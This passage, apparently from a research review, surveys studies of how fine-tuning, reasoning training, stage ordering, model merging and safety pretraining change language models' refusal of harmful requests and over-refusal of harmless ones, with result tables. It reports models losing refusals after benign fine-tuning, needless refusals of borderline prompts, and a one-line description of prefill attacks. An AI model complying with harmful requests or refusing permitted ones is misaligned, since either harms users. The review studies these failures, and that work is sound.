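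Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. This suggests that the fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests but had stopped refusing them. The team checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, which would not reveal new refusals of borderline prompts.

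Some of the safety loss reported after fine-tuning comes from how safety is measured. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions replied with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

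On the tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally increased during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined. By the last pass, when the models usually did best at their new task, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had become less safe on average. Both this study and Guo and colleagues' study used Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference between their results must come from the training data, the LoRA settings or the way each team measured safety.

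### Reasoning training after safety training

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often make one by further training a model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and this training can weaken its refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen model on worked solutions. The share of harmful answers to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts rose from 16.7% to 60.4%.

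The training method may matter as much as the subject. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which rewards the model only if a program can confirm that its answer is correct. Averaged over several models and five sets of harmful prompts, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8.

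The theory of penalized training predicts that such rewards should not change refusal. If every response to a harmful request earns a reward of zero, training favors none of them and their probabilities do not change. Cho and colleagues prove more generally that average safety stays constant if correctness and safety are statistically independent. Like the order-independence theorem, their proof assumes that training reaches its exact optimum.

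However, the average includes models that had little refusal to lose. One math model gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before reinforcement learning began. The runs that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct make a closer comparison:

| Reasoning training | Harmful responses, BeaverTails |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | 15.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
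| Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised harmful responses by about 6 points on these prompts, less than supervised fine-tuning did. On the four smaller prompt sets, the same model's harmful responses changed by at most about 2 points. The training data also differed, so the training method may not explain the whole gap between the two methods.

Safety does not erode in every model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples and looked for cases where safety fell but reasoning did not. They found this in two Qwen2.5 models, where harmful compliance rose from 10.0% to 20.3% (3 billion parameters) and from 13.3% to 25.3% (7 billion). They did not find it in two runs of the 14-billion model, or in a Gemma or a Ministral model. The Ministral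 model's reasoning got substantially worse, but its harmful compliance did not increase.

### What late safety training costs

If reasoning training weakens refusal, a developer can add safety training afterwards. Huang and colleagues did this with two datasets of 1,000 harmful questions each. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other dataset, SafeChain, has answers with long chains of thought. Reasoning accuracy below is the average of three math and science tests.

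| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers at nearly twice the original rate. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability a "safety tax."

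Safety training can reduce accuracy without making a model safer. Training another reasoning model, LIMO, on SafeChain cut its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The same data lowered accuracy by only 1 point in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's outputs). Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because a closely related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's text.

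That explanation suggests that the form of the safety data is a cause. A second stage containing only short thoughts doesn't train a model to keep reasoning at length, and DirectRefusal included no math or science problems to counteract this. The experiment therefore measures the harm from one kind of late safety stage, which a better mixture of examples might reduce.

Later methods are meant to make the safety stage resemble the reasoning stage. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between the two stages. It proposes that the model identify the problem, assess whether it is harmful, and then solve it or refuse. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples so that the training text stays close to what it would normally write.

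*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) splits safety training into two stages. The model first learns to judge whether its own responses break written safety rules. Reinforcement learning then builds on that judgment by rewarding safe responses. *SAVeR²* (2026) similarly begins with supervised examples of reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult prompts for reinforcement learning.

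The choice of safety data matters even with plain supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that training on the STAR-1 dataset consistently improved safety and largely preserved competition math scores, but accuracy on hard science questions dropped noticeably. A developer who tested reasoning only on math could have missed this drop. Other safety datasets with long chains of thought improved safety marginally or made it worse.

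### Where developers place safety training

Published pipelines rarely separate the two stages as cleanly as experiments do. Huang and colleagues modeled their safety-tax experiment on the technical report for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. After reinforcement learning for reasoning, DeepSeek added "a secondary reinforcement learning stage aimed at improving the model's helpfulness and harmlessness", which also continued to refine reasoning. The safety-tax experiment instead trained only on harmful questions, so it may overstate how much a mixed stage like DeepSeek's reduces reasoning ability.

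OpenAI's deliberative alignment also adds safety training after reasoning training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), it starts from a reasoning model without safety alignment, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reason about written safety specifications, and then applies reinforcement learning. Meta trained helpfulness and safety more jointly in Llama 2, using a threshold rule to apply scores for both within the same reinforcement learning process.

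These pipelines differ in model, data and algorithm as well as order, so comparing the finished models would not show which order works best. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model in both orders.

### An experiment with both orders

Plaut ran such an experiment in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which agents operate simulated tools to do things like change a patient's medication or free disk space. One language model acts as the agent, another simulates what the tools return, and a third scores the result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The original instructions for scoring helpfulness asked whether the agent completed the task safely, so Plaut removed all references to safety from them.

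To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and collected 3,888 attempts. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt. Plaut then used DPO to train on pairs of attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. For joint training, each attempt's score was the average of its safety and helpfulness scores.

The starting models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, all of which their developers had already safety-trained. Plaut expected them to behave safely at first and lose that safety during helpfulness training, but they scored poorly on safety from the start because they usually acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. Plaut therefore added a safety stage and tested whether its effects would last.

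Plaut trained each model on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once. In the two-stage runs, the second stage used the first stage's model as its reference. Plaut repeated everything with penalties of β = 0.05 and 0.1, and with three random splits of the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. Of the two evaluators, Plaut scored the final models with the one not used in their training, so they could not do well just by exploiting one evaluator's biases.

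Averaging the published scores for β = 0.05 across the four models and both evaluators gives:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety training survived with

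safety persistence = [Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S means safety training, H means helpfulness training, and (S, H) means safety first. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training took away none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it took away all of it. With the averages above, the result is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 0.84. Plaut calculated persistence for each model separately and also got an average of 0.84, at both penalty strengths. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

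Helpfulness persistence uses the same formula with the two objectives swapped. It averaged 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.04 at β = 0.1, so safety training removed nearly all the difference that earlier helpfulness training had made.

### Persistence or a stronger safety signal

Both two-stage models ended much closer to the safety-only model than to the helpfulness-only one, whether safety was trained first or second. They differed from each other by only 0.11 points in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness. The high figure for safety is therefore not evidence that the effects of the first stage withstand the second.

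Adding the two persistence values gives a rough test of whether order mattered, assuming that all the models lie on a straight line between the helpfulness-only and safety-only results. The sum would be 0 if the second stage always erased the effect of the first, and 2 if the first stage's effect always survived intact. If order made no difference, both two-stage models would land at the same point and the sum would be 1. Plaut's averages add up to 0.95 at β = 0.05 and 0.88 at β = 0.1.

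These sums are consistent with the order-independence theorem. The experiment approximately met the theorem's conditions by using equal penalties and an advancing reference model. The sums for individual models ranged from 0.68 to 1.16, so order may still have had a modest effect in some of them. The joint runs also gave results close to those of the two-stage runs, although they used different pairs.

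The safety training may have dominated because the helpfulness training was weak. Helpfulness-only training left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21. A lack of data probably wasn't the reason, since the helpfulness datasets had over 10,000 pairs each, nearly as many as the safety datasets. The starting models may have had little left to learn, though some of the GPT models that Plaut tested scored above 2.5. After safety training, the models clearly had room to improve, but helpfulness training recovered only about 0.14 of the 0.73 points they had lost.

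Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective overall but has not ruled this out. The penalty alone can't explain why the second stage moved the models so little, because the safety stage had the same penalty and moved them much further. A direct test would be to strengthen the helpfulness stage until it clearly improved the starting models, then apply it after safety training. If safety still persisted, that would be much stronger evidence that it resists later training.

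Plaut's use of LoRA is another reason for caution, because full training might have lowered the persistence figure. Plaut had too little memory to train all the weights, but got similar results with a larger LoRA adapter and cites research in which adapters of that size often matched full training. That research does not establish whether LoRA erases earlier behavior as fast as full training does. In Guo and colleagues' short runs, LoRA preserved refusal where full fine-tuning destroyed it.

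The experiment also covers only one benchmark, one algorithm and four open models, none of them near the state of the art. Joint training had 2,093 pairs from one evaluator and 3,580 from the other, because few attempts scored well on both objectives. Plaut ran three passes through this data instead of one, but the extra passes added no new examples.

### Safety as checking before acting

Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate requests that leave out important information. In one, the user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the drug and specify the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

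A complete refusal would typically score 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that looked up the missing information and then acted safely could score 3 for both. Refusing is itself dangerous in some tasks, such as when a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Safety in this experiment therefore mostly means checking before acting, and the fact that it persisted is weak evidence that refusal of harmful requests would persist too.

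Helpfulness training may also be less likely to remove checking than flat refusal, because a model that asks a sensible question still gets most of the helpfulness score. Plaut similarly suggests that safe behavior may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, however, shows the model answering every request immediately.

Even so, the trained agents did not learn to be both safe and helpful. Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness from the starting model were negatively correlated (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives at once gave a result near the same line.

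This trade-off did not appear in the training data, where safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01) and some attempts scored highly on both. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and above 2.1 for safety with both evaluators. Smaller models may lack the skill to imitate those attempts, or it may have been easier for DPO to teach them to stop and ask. Plaut's results do not distinguish these explanations.

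### The order of examples within safety training

Order can also matter within a single training objective. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether DPO teaches refusal better when it starts with easy pairs and moves on to hard ones. They used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the built-in refusal, so they could teach safety almost from scratch.

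Existing preference data needed heavy filtering first. In 82% of the pairs they took from PKU-SafeRLHF, even the safer response was unsafe. Of 92,840 pairs from two public datasets, they kept the 10,931 that contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one.

To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had each model respond to every prompt before training and calculated

m = cos(model's response, safe response) − cos(model's response, unsafe response),

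where cos measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A high m marks an easy pair, because the model's own response already resembles the safe one.

Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the ranked pairs into three stages and updates the reference model after each. Within a stage, training draws from a pool that begins with the easiest pairs and grows roughly with the square root of elapsed time, so half the pairs are in the pool a quarter of the way through. Kumar and colleagues compared it with standard DPO and with versions that used only some of its parts. The figures below are averages over the three models, and those for harmful responses cover three benchmarks. A prefill attack forces the model to continue from the opening words of a harmful answer.

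| Training | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful responses | Prefill attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% | 45.3% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% | 40.8% |
| Competence sampling | Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% | 33.2% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% | 34.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool within each | Updated | 9.9% | 22.6% |

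Ordering the pairs, with no other change, reduced harmful responses by about 4 points. The growing pool reduced them by nearly 10, but it also changes how often each pair appears. Easy pairs enter the pool first, so the model trains on them most. A control run that repeated each pair as often as the growing pool does, but in random order, would show how much of the gain comes from the repetition.

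By the end of training, Staged-Competence separated safe from unsafe responses by about 2.5 times as much as standard DPO. Part of the difference may arise because updating the reference model lets the trained model move further from its starting point, so standard DPO with a weaker penalty might close some of the gap.

The curriculum's gains carried over to types of harm that were rare in training. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and the rate of harmful responses to such requests fell from 24.2% under standard DPO to 3.8% under the curriculum. The rate fell by about three quarters both across all the rare categories (from 29.7% to 7.5%) and across the common ones (from 16.5% to 4.4%).

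Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% for both standard DPO and Staged-Competence, so the safer models had not started refusing everything. XSTest is too easy to rule out a smaller increase in over-refusal. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Kumar and colleagues also applied the curriculum to the original releases of the three models, which still had their developers' safety training. Those models already gave very few harmful responses, and the curriculum kept their safety the same or improved it slightly.

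## Training two models apart and combining them

In staged training, the second stage can overwrite what the model learned in the first. A developer can avoid this by training two copies of the model separately, one for each objective, and then combining them. However, the objectives may still conflict when the developer combines the copies.

### How weight merging works

Merging starts from one model with weights θ₀. The developer trains one copy for helpfulness, which gives weights θ_H, and another for safety, which gives θ_S. Linear merging then takes a weighted average of every weight:

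θ_merged = α θ_H + (1 − α) θ_S = θ₀ + α (θ_H − θ₀) + (1 − α)(θ_S − θ₀).

In the second form, the merged model is the starting model plus a fraction of each copy's change. Researchers call each change (θ_H − θ₀ or θ_S − θ₀) a task vector. Averaging dilutes both kinds of training. For example, if helpfulness training raised a weight by 0.4 and safety training left it unchanged, merging with α = 0.5 raises it by only 0.2. Task arithmetic doesn't require the fractions to sum to 1, so it can add both task vectors at full strength.

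The earlier invented example, in which a model complies with a harmful request, refuses it or gives safe help, can illustrate the effect of dilution. Suppose the weight changes are small enough that log-probabilities change in proportion to them. An equal average then replaces each training factor with its square root, and harmful compliance ends at 30.0%. It would be 15.2% if one model learned both objectives fully or if both task vectors were added at full strength. The approximation becomes less accurate for real networks as training moves their weights further.

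SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one copy's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the overall size of the weights. If the two copies are very similar, the arc and the line are nearly the same.

TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, chooses whether each weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. If helpfulness training raised a weight by 0.4 and safety training lowered it by 0.1, an equal linear merge raises it by 0.15. TIES would typically keep only the larger change and raise the weight by 0.4. DARE-TIES first drops some of the changes at random.

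All these methods work best if both models are fine-tuned from the same starting model. Networks trained from different random starts can learn similar features in different neurons, so averaging them blends unrelated weights. Copies of one model begin with identical neurons, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly.

### Merging against a 15% safety mixture

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared merging with joint training in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The researchers started from a version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere that had not been optimized for safety. They trained it on mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, then merged the 0% and 100% versions and used the 15% version as the joint-training baseline.

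GPT-4 judged whether replies to red-team prompts were harmful, and compared replies to 200 ordinary prompts with the starting model's replies. These are the DPO results, averaged over the six languages:

| Model | Reduction in harmful replies | Win rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% safety data | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% safety data | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 48.6% | 75.0% |
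| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP beat the mixture by 3.1 points on harm and 7.0 points on ordinary prompts. TIES reduced harm by 10.4 points more than the mixture did, but its win rate was 7.4 points lower.

The model trained only on safety data also beat the mixture on both measures, and it beat the TIES merge on both. Merging's advantage may therefore come partly from the larger share of safety data used to train the merged models. Aakanksha and colleagues also searched for good merging weights but kept the baseline at 15% safety data. Mixtures with 30% or 50% would have made a fairer comparison. Neither test measured over-refusal directly, so a merged model could have won on ordinary prompts while refusing many borderline ones.

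Merging was sometimes less safe than the mixture. With DPO, the linear merge reduced harm by about 6 points less than the mixture did, and with supervised fine-tuning by 7.5 points less. TIES was the safest merge with DPO, but with supervised fine-tuning it fell 11.4 points short of the mixture.

In English, all four DPO merges were less safe than the mixture. The mixture reduced harmful replies by 68.8%, compared with 59.7% for TIES, 56.1% for SLERP, 53.2% for DARE-TIES and 33.4% for the linear merge. The model with no safety data reduced them by 59.1%, so three of the merged models were less safe in English than either of the models they combined. SLERP's better average came from gains in Hindi, Arabic, French and Russian, which outweighed losses in English and Spanish.

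SLERP's advantage over linear merging may come mostly from varying the blend ratio rather than from interpolating along an arc. The team changed the ratio gradually through the model for every method except linear merging, which used one fixed ratio. Testing a linear merge with a varying ratio would separate the two explanations.

Merging with SLERP before DPO rather than after DPO increased the reduction in harm from 57.8% to 61.2% but lowered the win rate from 78.0% to 74.0%.

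Another of their experiments matched data proportions better, though it separated languages instead of objectives. They trained six models, one per language, each with 15% safety data, and merged them with TIES. The merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than a single model trained on all six languages, and its win rate was up to 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked even better, which suggests some interference between languages.

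### When one copy changes more than the other

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) counted refusals of harmless prompts in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, one to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade medical prompts by four levels of harm.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Grading accuracy |
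|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal copy | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Grading copy | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |

The merged models kept most of the refusal behavior but lost the ability to grade harm. The linear merge over-refused less than the refusal copy, but both had the same 62-point gap between their refusal rates on jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Merging had made the model refuse less often without making it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

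The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so the copies had not learned directly opposite changes. But the refusal copy had trained on far more data, and its task vector was 4 to 5 times as large in every layer. If the imbalance were reversed, a short safety run could lose much of its effect when merged with a much longer helpfulness run.

Dataset size was only part of the explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal copy on a dataset as small as the grading one, three of the four merging methods still left grading accuracy at 10.5% or less. The fourth, DARE-TIES, raised it to 20.0%, still below the 25% expected from guessing, and the merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

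The same experiment supports the doubt about SLERP. The fine-tuned weights were so close to the starting model's that the merging software treated them as parallel, and SLERP gave almost the same results as linear merging.

Some newer methods are designed to protect safety. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LED-Merging, which uses gradients to locate important neurons and keeps conflicting updates apart.

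### Merging, mixing and sequential training

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured safety and over-refusal under all three approaches. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and divided ten preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, they trained one DPO model on each group and combined the five. For mixing, they trained one model on data from all the groups and tried three ways of selecting examples.

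Their merging method, RESM, splits the change in each layer into its main directions and reweights them to reduce noise and interference. For sequential DPO, they trained on three groups in turn: helpfulness with honesty, helpfulness with harmlessness, and helpfulness alone. They merged models for the same three groups.

In the table below, "safe" is the share of safe replies on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful prompts, and "answered" is the share of OR-Bench's borderline prompts that the model answered.

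| Training | Llama, safe | Llama, answered | Mistral, safe | Mistral, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 27.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Harmlessness data only | 92.4% | 27.9% | 85.4% | 69.5% |
| Best mixture overall | 92.1% | 50.1% | 81.9% | 75.3% |
| Plain average of five models | 91.7% | 41.5% | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| RESM merge of five models | 89.9% | 69.3% | 84.3% | 80.3% |
| Sequential DPO, three groups | 90.6% | 71.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% |
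| RESM merge, three groups | 89.3% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 87.7% |

On Mistral, the five-model RESM merge beat the best mixture on both measures. On Llama, its answer rate on borderline prompts was 19 points higher, but its safety score was 2.2 points lower. Yang and colleagues average safety and over-refusal into one harmlessness score, so a large drop in refusals can outweigh a small rise in harm. A developer who gave more weight to harm might choose the mixture for Llama.

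The choice of merging method mattered more than the choice between merging and mixing. On Llama, the share of borderline prompts answered ranged from 28.3% to 70.0% across merging methods, and plain averaging did worse than the best mixture. Merging also had more chances to produce a high score, because the team tested a dozen existing merging methods but only three mixtures.

Sequential DPO did about as well as merging. With the same three groups of data, the RESM merge answered more of the borderline prompts than sequential DPO, by about 4 percentage points on both models, and was about 1 point less safe. With 1,817 harmful prompts, a 1-point difference could be due to chance. The five-model merge is harder to compare with sequential DPO because it also used the data groups on honesty and harmlessness.

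### Merging along one training path

Wachi and colleagues combined staging with merging. They first trained a model for helpfulness, then trained it further for safety with a deliberately excessive safety weight λ. Finally, they averaged the weights of the helpful model and the overly safe one:

θ_merged = (1 − q) θ_H + q θ_HS,

where θ_HS are the weights after both stages. They tried q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which let them adjust the balance without more training. This gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than averaging one model trained only for helpfulness with another trained only for safety.

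This is probably because both models in the staged merge have had the full helpfulness training. Averaging them weakens only the safety change, whereas averaging two separately trained models weakens the helpfulness change too. Under the same approximation as before, the staged merge matches the best joint model with a safety weight of qλ. In the invented example, doubling λ and then averaging equally gives 15.2% harmful compliance, the same as full joint training. Merging the separately trained copies gives 30.0%.

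The evidence comes from the same model and small prompt sets as their order experiment, so it does not cover borderline prompts. The results favor merging models that were trained one after the other, so they do not support keeping the objectives fully apart.

### Distilling separate experts into one model

Some developers have recently combined specialists through on-policy distillation instead of averaging their weights. The final model, called the student, writes a response. At each position in that response, a specialist, called the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

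Reflection trained an agentic expert and an alignment expert separately for its open-weight model Beam, then merged them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the finished model, so they do not show whether joint training would have done better.

When a student model learns from several teachers, over-refusal can depend on which teacher handles each prompt. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage distilled twelve specialists into one model, assigning each training example to exactly one teacher. In such a system, sending every prompt that contains "kill" to a cautious safety teacher could teach the student to refuse harmless questions.

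Developers can also use both methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five models specialized in image and language tasks to create the student, then uses the same five models as the student's teachers.

### Keeping two models at use time

A developer can also keep both models and have them work together on each reply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Waltz* with WaltzRL, which starts from two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A conversation model writes a reply, and a feedback model labels it as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If there is a problem, the feedback model suggests a correction and the conversation model revises its reply once.

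The conversation model earns a reward of 1 for a reply that is safe and does not over-refuse, and 0 otherwise. The main reward for the feedback model is

reward of the revised reply − reward of the first reply,

which counts only if the feedback model labeled the first reply correctly. Advice that turns a harmful reply into a safe, useful one earns 1, and advice that leaves it harmful earns 0. Advice on a reply that was already good also earns 0, because the feedback model gives such advice only when it has mislabeled the reply.

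The feedback model first trains alone, with extra rewards for correct labels and a valid format, and then both models train together. The training prompts are jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and borderline prompts from OR-Bench. The table averages attack success across three benchmarks and over-refusal across two.

| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 26.5% | 25.7% |
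| Original Llama with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model, reinforcement learning and filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two models, only the feedback model trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, both models trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter, Llama Guard 4, replaces any reply it classifies as unsafe with a refusal, which lowers attack success but increases over-refusal. A feedback model can also recommend replacing a refusal with an answer. Training only the feedback model resulted in 14.2% over-refusal, while training both models resulted in 7.6% and slightly lower attack success.

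Ordinary reinforcement learning on one model achieved most of the reduction in over-refusal, bringing it down to 8.6%. Adding a second model mainly improved resistance to attack. The results were similar on FORTRESS, a benchmark that supplied no training prompts. Attack success was 22.8% for the single model and 6.2% for WaltzRL, while over-refusal was nearly the same, at 5.2% and 5.4%.

WaltzRL trains one model to answer and another to check its answers. The rewards for both penalize harmful replies and needless refusals, so helpfulness and harmlessness are not split between the models. WaltzRL also uses more computation than the single model it is compared with, because it trains a second model and can revise its replies. Comparing it with a single model trained to check and revise its own replies would better test whether the second set of weights helps.

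Combining the models adds little overhead in ordinary use. The feedback model triggered a revision on 6.7% of general prompts, and on fewer than half of the prompts even in benchmarks made up entirely of jailbreaks or borderline requests. Training included no general helpfulness data, yet the conversation model's scores on knowledge tests changed by at most 1 point. However, the added protection depends on running both models, and anyone with the weights could run the conversation model alone.

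## Teaching refusal during pretraining

All the methods described so far start from a model that has finished pretraining, usually on web text that includes harmful material. A developer can instead change the pretraining text by removing harmful passages, rewriting them or adding examples of refusal. Developers hope that later training will be less likely to erase refusal if the model learned it alongside language and facts.

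### Rewriting harmful web text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of text.

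The team turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations so that the refusals did not all look like chatbot transcripts. They also rewrote the dialogues as educational articles about why the behavior is wrong.

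The last intervention keeps harmful passages in the training data but labels them with a special tag for potentially unsafe content. The team inserted this tag at a random 5% of positions in each harmful passage. The tag never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it where the surrounding text is harmful.

Pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters were prompted with the openings of harmful texts before any instruction tuning. The standard model continued 44% of them harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models had low attack success rates.

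The differences reappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems. Attack success for the standard model nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, while the full set of interventions kept it to 8.4%. To find out which interventions mattered, the team added them one at a time and measured attack success after the math training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
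|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education articles added | 20.0% |
| With tags added | about 8% |

In these figures, the moral education articles lowered attack success by only 5 points, less than any other addition, although Maini and colleagues credit them with the largest gain. The order of the additions may matter, since the articles retell the refusal dialogues and might have helped more without those dialogues.

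The tags gave the largest single drop, about 12 points, but part of it probably comes from SafeBeam, a generation method that uses the tags to avoid harmful continuations. The tagged models' instruction tuning also included some tagged examples, but these alone cannot explain the result, because a model trained with the tags only during instruction tuning ended at about 30%.

The team tested over-refusal with 300 harmless prompts on controversial or harmful-sounding topics from the PHTest benchmark. The safety-pretrained models were at least as helpful as the standard one, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal. A sample of 300 prompts could easily miss a difference of a few points.

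*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) changes the training objective as well as the text. During pretraining, an existing post-trained model helps assign rewards to passages the new model writes, and the new model is trained with reinforcement learning to write passages that earn higher rewards. Continuing an existing model's pretraining this way improved safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary pretraining.

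### Removing harmful text

Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text was less safe than one trained on raw web text. They suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with toxic language. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, which made up as much as 25% of the data. An automatic tool then scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

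Before any further training, a model with 10% toxic data scored 49.5 on one set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for a model with none. After DPO on general preference data, the order reversed:

| Toxic share of pretraining data | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

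Toxic pretraining data barely improved the results of supervised fine-tuning, so its advantage depends on the method applied after pretraining. Li and colleagues also found that toxic and harmless text were easier to distinguish using the activations of a model trained on 25% toxic data. They argue that a model with a clearer representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it.

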